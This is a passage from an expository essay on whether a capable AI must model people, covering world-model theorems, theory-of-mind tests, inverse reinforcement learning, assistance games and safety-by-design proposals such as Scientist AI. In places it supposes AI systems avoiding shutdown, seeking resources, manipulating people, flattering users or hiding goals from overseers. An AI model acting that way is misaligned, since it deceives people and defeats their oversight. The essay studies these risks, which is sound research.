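The proof recovers one probability at a time. To work out how often a person accepts a proposal, the investigator only needs the agent to be good at about n goals that involve proposing things to that person. If the agent is bad at those goals, she can't learn anything about the person from its skill at other goals. The theorem therefore shows that a system must be able to predict people if it can reliably steer them through long sequences of events, but not that every highly capable system models people. A system confined to physics or mathematics might be superhuman without being able to steer people this way.

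In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) build their theory around this unevenness. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions from the current state alone, without randomness, no bound below 1 on its failure rate can hold at every goal depth, because it will always fail at some sufficiently deep goal. They think it is more realistic to certify an agent's model in pieces. On websites, for instance, success often depends on a single step such as logging in, and an agent that understands this step can be badly wrong about the rest of the site.

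For each piece that passes their test, they prove that the error is at most

(1/(2(n+1))) × (1/(1−2δ)) + (δ/(1−2δ)) × P(1−P).

For the person who accepts half of all proposals, with δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.08 at n = 11, a third of the limit that Richens and colleagues give. At n = 1,001 it gives 0.03, slightly worse than their limit, because the second term doesn't shrink as n grows. The test also has the practical drawback that whoever runs it must already know how often the person accepts, because the true probability is one of its inputs.

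Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals must all be achieved straight after its first action, nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from its choices, even if it chooses perfectly. A program that only has to choose which of two offers Martin is more likely to accept today can rank them without knowing whether he accepts the better one nine times in ten or one time in ten. A ranking isn't enough for deeper goals, because the agent has to combine many uncertain steps.

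An agent with a single goal also needs to know much less than a general one. *How much information does an optimal policy contain* considers agents that maximise a reward depending only on the state of the environment. Someone who knows nothing about the environment gains log₂(number of actions) bits of information per state by learning the best policy. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment has up to 1,900 independent probabilities. Even a superintelligence that only wanted paperclips would have to pursue many intermediate goals, such as buying wire and not being switched off, and if these were varied enough it would need to know more than such an agent.

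### What the model might leave out

An agent that needs a model of people can still be ignorant of rare events. If someone accepts only one proposal in a hundred, then with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 the formula allows an error of about 0.015, so the agent's model could put the probability of this person accepting a proposal at zero. Some of the most important facts about people, such as which drug will react badly with a food they eat, concern events that rarely happen to any one person.

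The assumptions about the environment fit people badly. If the probabilities never change, the thousandth proposal to someone has to be as likely to work as the first, but most people would respond differently by then. If every state can be reached from every other, nothing is irreversible, so nobody in the environment can die, or find out that the agent has been lying and remember it permanently. Richens and colleagues expect that agents would find learning even harder in more realistic environments, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't prove that agents in such environments contain a model.

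The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses its model. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) gave the conference version of their paper a stronger title, *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more accurate than "need" because they prove that the information is present in the agent's policy. They do not claim that the agent consults it when planning, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. An investigator can work out the probabilities from the agent's choices, just as she could work out a bus timetable from a punctual commuter's habits.

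More importantly for step 3, the recovered model may be purely behavioural. It gives the probability that a person in one state will move to another after a given action, and if the states describe only visible behaviour, the model need not include beliefs or desires.

A harder test of competence may require more knowledge. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents that can adapt when the environment itself changes must have learned what causes what. Suppose a grocery program tracks whether Martin is worried about his heart and whether he has grapefruit in his basket. Its figures might be the same whether the worry makes him buy grapefruit or the grapefruit makes him think about his heart. As long as his circumstances stay the same, the program can pursue new goals without information about which causes which. But if a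 doctor cures the worry, the program needs that information to predict what he will buy. A superintelligence would change people's circumstances a great deal, so it would probably need causal knowledge of this kind. It might still be able to rely on causes that are not thoughts, such as the time since Martin last visited a doctor.

### Hidden states and agents that toss coins

The original theorem assumed that the agent could see everything, but an agent can't observe minds directly. In February, Cifuentes (2026) removed this assumption, along with the assumption that the agent never acts at random, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

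If the agent randomises its choices, δ must be less than 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent, and the investigator would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the agent has to choose the right button more often than the wrong one when one is much better than the other, and the investigator can estimate the probability from the point where the more frequent choice switches. This estimate is less accurate than for an agent that doesn't randomise. With 100 proposals to the person who accepts half the time, and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.08, compared with 0.05.

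The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even for an agent that cannot see anything. There is no deadline, so a blind agent can wander at random until it has made all the proposals. It only has to know which button to press at the start. This works because the goals refer to the true state of the world, including parts that the agent can't observe. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to the agent's observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the true probabilities, and that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

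Both exceptions matter when the environment contains people. A shop's program might aim to get Martin to click "accept", which it observes. The theorem does not require the program to model whether he was pleased, confused, or clicking by accident. If it aimed to please him, it would need to model how its actions affected his pleasure, but its designers would also need a way to tell whether it had succeeded.

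Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that the agent has to be good at. His agent only chooses between two sequences, such as r acceptances or s refusals in a row, which have probabilities P^r and (1−P)^s. If a perfect agent prefers two acceptances to three refusals, P must be at least 0.43. Enough of these choices narrow P down. For agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than before. The environment still has to be finite and unchanging, with every state reachable from every other.

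### What current systems represent about people

Today's language models learned to model people from human writing, not by meeting the conditions of a theorem. Experiments on them can show what this training can produce, but not what a system trained on something else would need.

Centaur is an attempt to build a general model of human behaviour (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Nature, 2025). The researchers took Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and logic problems, in which over 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They then tested it on participants they had kept out of the training data. On average, Centaur gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a participant actually made, compared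 with about 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments and about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the paper's likelihood scores.) Centaur also did better than the other models when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

Several psychologists doubt that this amounts to a model of human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some of the tasks with an instruction to always choose a certain letter. Someone who understood the new instruction would have followed it, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original ones.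 It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that did not depend on what the participants thought they were doing. Centaur is therefore good evidence that a machine can predict what people do in familiar experiments, but it does little to show that the machine represents their beliefs and reasoning.

Tests of theory of mind look for those beliefs more directly. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 short stories, such as one in which Mary takes a can of crisps to a supermarket till and the crisps inside are mouldy. The researchers asked language models whether Mary knew about the mould, what she would do next, and whether her behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, almost always answered the first question correctly, but it predicted behaviour correctly in only 49.5 per cent of the stories and judged it correctly in only 15.3 per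 cent. When the researchers reminded it of its first answer and prompted it to reason about what the person knew, those scores rose to 93.5 and 94.7 per cent. This suggests that the model had failed to apply information it already had. Later models may well do this without a reminder.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, argue that most such tests measure the wrong thing. A person who can predict what an opponent will do normally acts on the prediction, so psychologists can test the prediction and assume the action will follow. When the researchers had language models play simple games with a partner, many predicted the partner's moves well but struggled to adapt their own, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. Adapting is more relevant to the question of what competence requires, because the theorem of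 Richens and colleagues is based on what an agent does. An agent that predicts people accurately but cannot use its predictions would not meet the theorem's conditions, even though it plainly contains a model.

Researchers can also look for models of people inside a system instead of judging from its answers. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the numbers passing through the network. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues used probes to detect whether a character in a story held a true or a false belief. When they altered the corresponding numbers, the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions changed, so the representation affected its answers.

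Language models also represent the person they are talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a Llama 2 model's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class. When they changed an estimate inside the model without changing the user's words, the model answered the same question differently. They also built a display that let users see and correct these estimates. The probes may be less accurate with real people, because they were trained mostly on conversations in which a language model played the user. Estimating someone's age and class is also far from knowing what they believe or want. Still, nobody had designed the model to form these estimates or use them in its answers.

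## Is a model of human behaviour enough to find out what people value?

A perfect model of a person's behaviour would predict what they would buy, say or click in any situation, but it might still not reveal what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer what people want from how they behave.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers give a machine a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes somebody's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard of success depends on what the inferred reward is for. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a driver can use any inferred reward that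 makes the robot drive well, but if the robot is meant to serve the driver, it matters whether that reward is the driver's real motive.

The machine also needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. A common one is that people are noisily rational, choosing an action a with probability proportional to e^(βR(a)), where R(a) is its reward and β measures how reliably they choose. Suppose Ruth eats cake on nine evenings out of ten and fruit on the tenth. With β = 1, the machine infers that cake is worth about 2.2 units more to her than fruit, because e^2.2 is about 9. If Ruth is trying to give up cake and failing, this inference is wrong, and watching her for another year will only make the machine more confident in it.

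### One habit, several explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could infer about people's preferences without assuming that they choose well. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The planner takes in a reward function and produces a policy π, which gives an action for every situation. The machine sees only π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with what it sees if p(R) = π.

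To keep the example simple, let Ruth eat cake every evening, though she could always have fruit.

| Explanation | R(cake) | R(fruit) | Planner | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | More cake |
| She wants to be healthy and lacks self-control | 0 | 1 | Picks whatever is sweetest | Locking the cake away |
| She dislikes cake and chooses against her own interest | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Taking the cake away |
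| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Always picks cake | Nothing |

All four explanations predict cake every evening. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that behaviour alone can never rule out a reward function. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, because p can ignore R and produce π anyway.

A cleverer observation would not settle what Ruth values. If she asks a friend to lock up the cake, we might conclude that she wants to be healthy, but someone who thinks she wants cake can say that the request was the mistake, perhaps because she was trying to impress the friend. Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the men who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected show how unreliable such answers can be. Further observation would also add nothing to the proof, which already gives the machine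 the whole of π, including what Ruth would do in situations that never arise.

Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best choice unchanged. The same behaviour can also be best under two reward functions in one environment, but a machine can often tell them apart by watching the person in other environments, provided the person chooses well in all of them.

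A machine that doesn't know R might try to act cautiously. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem about regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and the machine always serves Ruth cake, it could lose her 2 units an evening, because she might value cake at −1 and fruit at 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them would reduce the worst expected loss to 1 unit, and no other policy could reduce it further. The theorem covers only the worst case, not how likely that case is.

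### Why a preference for simple explanations fails

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Nobody would seriously believe that Ruth dislikes everything she chooses, so it would be natural to expect simplicity to remove the silly explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and find that some of the silliest explanations are among the simplest. They call three of them degenerate:

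- (p_π, 0). The planner produces π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is always zero. Ruth wants nothing and follows a script.
- (p_g, R_π). The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else. She wants exactly what she does, so if she trips over the cat, she wanted to trip.
- (−p_g, −R_π). The planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and whatever Ruth does has the lowest reward. Her whole life is a mistake.

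These pairs are simple because a short program can build each of them from π. Applying the planner in any other compatible pair to its reward function also produces π. So K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair (p, R), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces a pair and c is a small constant. The constant depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that expresses the true explanation of Ruth in a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a language that can express operations like "pick the highest" and "reverse the sign" briefly, as ordinary languages can.

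They also show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before using it, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If the sensible explanation of Ruth's behaviour is that she wants to be healthy but lacks self-control, an almost equally simple one is that she wants to be ill and pursues illness incompetently, and a machine that accepted the second explanation would try to make her ill.

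The weak part of the paper is its claim, offered only as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a full account of someone's biases needs many numbers, such as how much an irrelevant figure shifts the price that person would pay for chocolate, and how much it shifts the price for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. But a very complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate behaviour that is even more complicated. The same reasoning would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where "whatever happens, happens" is compatible with every observation, yet simplicity has served physicists well. If a person's brain really does contain something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest description of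 that person's behaviour might include them.

I don't think this criticism touches the reversed signs, though.

A physicist can ignore a pair of minus signs that cancel out, because both versions of the law make the same predictions. But a machine that helps Ruth discards the planner and pursues R alone, so the sign of R determines whether it works for or against what she values. Armstrong makes a similar distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people attribute beliefs and desires to things in order to predict them, whereas Armstrong is interested in attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them. A description that is excellent for prediction may be useless for that purpose.

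### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Designers can exclude the degenerate pairs by hand, but variants remain, such as a planner that follows a fixed script except on Sundays. To reach the sensible explanation, designers need assumptions about what people are likely to want or which behaviour counts as error, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. Observation can't supply these, for the same reason that, in Hume's view, facts about what is can't tell anyone what ought to be.

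People work out what others want every day, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Most people would accept that someone who is red in the face and shouting is angry, or that a choice someone regrets every morning is probably a mistake. Writing all of these assumptions down is much harder than using them.

Psychology can supply some of the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour. For example, many people discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward is worth roughly its full value divided by (1 + delay). Suppose Ruth values cake at 4 and the benefit of skipping it at 10, but the benefit arrives three days after the cake would. Three days beforehand, cake is worth 4/4 = 1 to her and skipping it is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, so she resolves to skip it. When the cake is in front of her, it is worth 4 and skipping it only 2.5, so she eats it. A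 machine that accounted for this bias could recover both values from her broken resolutions. Its designers would still have to decide that the resolution, rather than the eating, expresses what she wants.

Machines can also learn the planner from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer a reward function directly from behaviour, even when that behaviour is suboptimal. Somebody has to supply training examples in which the reward is already known, and those examples bring in the normative assumptions. Training on human ratings has the same difficulty, because it needs a model of how people's wants turn into ratings. To reduce the mismatch between such models and people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study whether people can learn to state their preferences in the way the model assumes.

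No model of human error will be completely right. Skalse and Abate write that a full account of how preferences relate to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. In practice, designers need to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one. Skalse and Abate describe earlier experiments in which wrong models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved, which gives designers some reason to study psychology.

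Brain data would help less than one might expect. On the Alignment Forum, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would be enough. Byrnes guessed that we would also need a function that takes the model as input and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. A scan might show one circuit in Ruth's brain responding to cake and another to her plan to lose weight. That would make the scripted planner implausible, since she evidently isn't following a script. But the scan wouldn't show whether the first circuit was a desire or a temptation, so somebody would have to decide.

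This supports a modest form of step 3 of the argument, that having the facts about values means representing human cognition. A planner describes the reasoning and errors behind behaviour, so any system that separates what Ruth wants from what she does has a cognitive model of her. That model may be extremely crude. For example, "people are noisily rational" is a cognitive model, and it works perfectly well for someone who likes cake and doesn't regret eating it.

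### Assistance games

A machine could remain uncertain about the reward function and keep learning, rather than infer it once and then pursue it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. If it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it learns to fetch coffee for her rather than to want coffee itself.

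In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.52, the human very slightly prefers paperclips. Considering only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes she chooses this way, and starts with every value of θ equally likely, would then estimate θ at 0.75 on average and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but a robot that interprets this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by choosing items that teach the robot her preferences than by choosing the items she likes best.

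This works only if the robot interprets her actions correctly. Calculating the best pair of strategies means assuming the two could agree on them in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a real robot could not count on. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. But the robot still needs a rule for how likely she is to take each action given each θ, and that rule is equivalent to Mindermann and Armstrong's planner. If the rule is wrong, the robot can become steadily more certain of the wrong θ. Recent work also keeps the other main assumption, that the human knows what she wants. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), she knows the true goal, and in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), she has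 private information about her preferences for the assistant to learn.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest assistance game described in this literature. An assistant helps someone build a house in the computer game Minecraft without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. A simulated human working alone completed about 71 per cent of the house with 200 actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80 per cent, and the human took 158 actions. When a real player broke one block off a wall that was too high, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks. It also saved real players a significant number of actions.

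Laidlaw and colleagues stress that the method needs an accurate model of the human, and found that the most useful models combined imitation of real players with planning. Unlike Ruth, their players had a plan of the house to follow, so there was a right answer and everybody knew what counted as a misplaced block.

A person may not have a reward function at all. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games can represent uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that some human values have no common measure, the robot in an assistance game is trying to learn something that doesn't exist. An approximate reward function is probably good enough for buying groceries or building a house in Minecraft. The objection is more serious for a superintelligence that would have to trade freedom against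 happiness for everybody.

### Have language models already learned human values?

People have written down a great many judgements about what counts as a mistake. Novels and advice columns are full of people who do something, regret it and explain why. A language model trained on this writing may learn the assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong say a machine can't learn from watching behaviour. Their theorem still holds, because writing is also behaviour, and designers make a normative assumption when they decide to believe what people write about their own mistakes, though it may be quite a good assumption.

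Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models' ability to judge outcomes should make people more optimistic about alignment. He distinguishes between a machine that understands human values, a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, and a machine that cares about the answer. He agrees that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but says they also expected the function to be hard to get. One of them, Nate Soares, wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". By 2023, anyone could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible reply. Barnett thought this was progress towards a function about as reliable as an ordinary person's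 judgement, though such a function would not make any machine care about its answers.

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get something complicated into the machine's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into its predictions. Another commenter compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is also a short instruction that nobody thinks solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning at every step.

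Barnett seems to be right that a usable source of moral judgements has some value, and that it arrived earlier than many people expected. His standard of reliability is less convincing. An ordinary person's judgement is good enough for ordinary questions, but the theorems of Cross and colleagues show that a function can be right almost everywhere and still lead a powerful optimiser to the worst outcome. Barnett replies to this sort of point that Yudkowsky's earlier essays asked only for the judgements that "you would make". That is a fair account of the essays, but it doesn't make the function safe to optimise.

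Later tests of moral judgement have had mixed results. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in Scientific Reports that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from The Ethicist, a column in the New York Times. These ratings measure approval of the advice, which a system could earn just by learning to please its judges. In a study published the same year in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with samples of Americans on realistic moral dilemmas. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so newer models with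 different training may not share them. But a function that values the same action differently depending on how it is described would be a poor target for an optimiser, which could choose whichever description scored higher.

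## Could a superintelligence be made safe without a model of people?

If a powerful optimiser can go badly wrong with almost any function meant to represent human values, designers might prefer a superintelligence that doesn't use one. Kumar and Garrabrant named several lines of research that can proceed without human models, including agents that people can safely interrupt, limits on side effects, systems with clear formal specifications, and some "oracles" that only answer questions. Other researchers have since added to the list. Most of these designs contain no description of what people value, but excluding all information about people is much harder.

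### A system that knows only physics

The strictest design is a superintelligence that works on physics, or on science and engineering more broadly, and learns nothing about people. It might train on simulations and mathematical problems instead of human writing. In a 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant thought it plausible that a superhuman physics system would be significantly easier to align than one that has to model people. He also saw a small but not negligible chance that systems without human models could be enough to save the world.

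His main reason was that a physics system doesn't need to model people at all, so its overseers could set a clear rule against it. He thought that after perhaps twenty years of hard work, researchers might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was modelling physics or people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system was modelling people to serve them or to manipulate them.

Shah agreed that some tasks require a lot of human modelling and that this brings a system closer to manipulation. Shah and Garrabrant differed over methods that use people as teachers. In iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed, people answer hard questions with the help of AI assistants, designers train a new AI to give similar answers, and that AI assists in the next round. Garrabrant worried that such methods put human psychology into the system. Shah suggested rating how much a system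 models people on a scale from 0 to 10, and argued that the rating depends mainly on the system's task, not on where the feedback comes from. In Shah's view, people could use these methods to train an excellent physics system without it learning much about them, while a system that sells insurance would learn a great deal about people under any training method.

Marking a system's answers right or wrong gives it little information about people, but Shah conceded during the conversation that also judging how it reasoned gives it much more. He guessed that in physics this might multiply the information by ten, a number he admitted making up, but that for a sales system it would add only about one per cent.

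Without human teachers, the system would have to learn to reason through something like evolution, and Shah thought it would be far easier to learn this from people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, shows that a machine can do valuable science without learning to reason like a person, but it is not a general reasoner. Garrabrant replied that designers could build in some of what people know about good reasoning without copying how people reason. He accepted that a system which evolved its own methods might think in alien ways nobody could follow. He considered this danger too different from the danger of human models to say which was worse, so he wanted researchers to study both. Shah thought the usual path, with human teachers, was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

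Shah also expected a physics system to lose its advantage as it became more capable. A slightly superhuman system that knows nothing about people can't trick them. A vastly superhuman one that had goals would probably seek more resources, so it would have a reason to learn about the people who control those resources. It might learn very quickly. Garrabrant did not want anyone to rely on such a system forever, because people must eventually make sure their values shape the future.

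It is also unclear what people would do with the system in the meantime. Byrnes, who took part in the questions afterwards, doubted that an AI unable to deal with people could compete with others or solve alignment. Garrabrant had suggested, as a deliberately silly example, that it might invent brain scanning and help turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, so that people could run copies of human minds to work out what to do next. Those copies would themselves be detailed models of humans, even though the AI that helped create them had none.

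### A power plant with neighbours

Kumar and Garrabrant describe four difficulties in avoiding human models. All four arise if a town asks a system that models only physics to design a power plant that people will live beside.

The system can solve equations about heat and steam, but it can't act on a request for "a good power plant". The difficulty of usefulness is that somebody has to turn the request into a problem in physics, such as producing electricity as cheaply as possible within limits on radiation, noise and the temperature of the river. Regulators have already done some of this, since a noise limit expresses a human need as a number. But Kumar and Garrabrant also doubt that access to a superintelligence that can solve well-specified problems would be enough to give people a good future. For example, the town might use its cheap electricity to make something terrible.

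The problem also contains information about people, which Kumar and Garrabrant call an implicit human model. A stricter noise limit from 11 pm to 7 am suggests that the neighbours sleep then. The height of the doors, the width of the evacuation road and the rise in demand at 6 pm are also clues about people. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. A superintelligence could infer more from such details than the engineers intended, although the details don't amount to a psychology.

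Specification is difficult because the list of limits will be incomplete. The cheapest plant design might give off a hum that is within the legal limit but keeps half the town awake, or it might leave the school in shadow all winter. A human architect would probably have thought of these problems without being told. Regulators based their limits on experience with ordinary plants, so the limits are less likely to cover the faults of a more original design. Kumar and Garrabrant could not see how to automate turning a vague request into a correct specification without modelling people.

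Finally, a rival system that models people might do better. It could predict when residents will use electricity, what mistakes tired operators will make, and which objections will come up at the planning hearing. Kumar and Garrabrant add that designers may want to copy aspects of human thinking that work well, and that these may be hard to separate from information about human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all. The power plant example suggests that a system could realistically do parts of a job, such as the turbine blades, without modelling people, but not the whole job. People would then have to do the rest themselves or give it to another system.

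### Obeying and accepting correction

An instruction-following system leaves ethics to its operators, and a corrigible one also lets them correct it, change it or shut it down. A system needs hardly any information about people to stop on command. Researchers have shown how to train some simple agents so that interruptions don't teach them to avoid being interrupted, and this training works the same way whether a person or an accident triggers the interruption.

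A system that obeys instructions needs more of a model of people, because it has to work out what its operators mean. If they ask for a plant that the neighbours won't mind, they don't want it to drug the neighbours. If they tell it never to mislead them, it has to keep track of what they believe, because a true statement can mislead someone who lacks the context. It therefore needs a cognitive model of at least its operators. But it may need to know much less about human values than a value-aligned system would. For example, it could recognise that brainwashing the town council is not allowed without knowing which films the councillors enjoy.

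Obedience can also conflict with good intentions. In the questions after Garrabrant and Shah's discussion, Joe Collman imagined asking a system built to reason like well-meaning people whether it likes bananas. If the system knew something that would save lives in the next five minutes, it would say that instead of answering. Shah replied that designers should want a helper who tries to do what the user wants, and Garrabrant said he wouldn't build the system out of Collman. But a helper like the one Shah described would be as willing to help a user run a swindle as build a power plant.

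### Proving that a system is safe

Engineers could also demand a proof before they switch the system on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states a property the system must have, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the power plant, the specification might be that the chance of anyone receiving more than a certain dose of radiation is below one in a million per year.

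The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it does not have to describe everything. A limit on radiation requires facts about human bodies and where people live, while a rule against deception would require facts about what people believe.

Where exact modelling isn't feasible, the world model should err on the side of caution, which offers a way to avoid modelling psychology. Engineers who don't know what a nuclear reactor's operators will do in an emergency can assume that they might press any button at any time, then prove that no sequence of buttons causes a meltdown. This method is less promising for a superintelligence that talks to people. If the model assumes that people might do anything after talking to the superintelligence, it must include the possibility that they build it a weapon, and the safety proof will fail. To rule this out, engineers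 would need to know what people can be talked into.

A proof about a model is also only as reliable as the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions are not enough for safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. Neural networks make proofs particularly difficult. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or differ significantly from how the best systems are usually trained. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model and build a version of it suitable for formal proof as they learn. It cites early successes with parts of this, but the full proposal is still a research programme. For now, proving safety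 from a world model suits machines with a narrow job and a well-understood environment.

### A predictor with no goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that understands people but has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, but it would not try to bring anything about. They suggested using it to speed up scientific research, check the actions of other AI systems, and help people build a superintelligence more safely.

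*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes their latest version, which works in three stages. The system first converts its sources into statements and separates what someone claimed from what is true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), if a company announces that its product is safe, the system records that the company said so but leaves open whether the product is safe.

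Designers then train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how probable any statement is given all this evidence. They never reward it for what happens after people read its predictions. A chatbot rewarded for approval has an incentive to say what people like to hear, whereas the Predictor is supposed to be indifferent to how people react. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

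In the last stage, ordinary computer code releases or withholds a prediction. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of some specified harm with and without the release, and withholds the prediction if release would raise the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), by more than a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and releasing a reactor design would raise the chance of a disaster from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so the code would withhold the design. But it would release an answer that raised the chance from 50 to 70 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.85. Designers would presumably choose a much lower threshold.

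Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor itself is unlikely to have a hidden goal and lie about the risks. To cause a serious disaster, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are extremely rare among the predictors that training might produce, and nothing in the training rewards them. From assumptions along these lines, they prove that the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is small.

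The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, Bengio and colleagues state what the first stage must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. The argument also doesn't cover misuse or unintentional errors, such as a wrong estimate of how a new reactor behaves. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio launched to develop the design, adds that the argument doesn't cover larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. For instance, someone could ask the Predictor which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues described this danger in their 2025 paper and said that dealing with it would take security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards.

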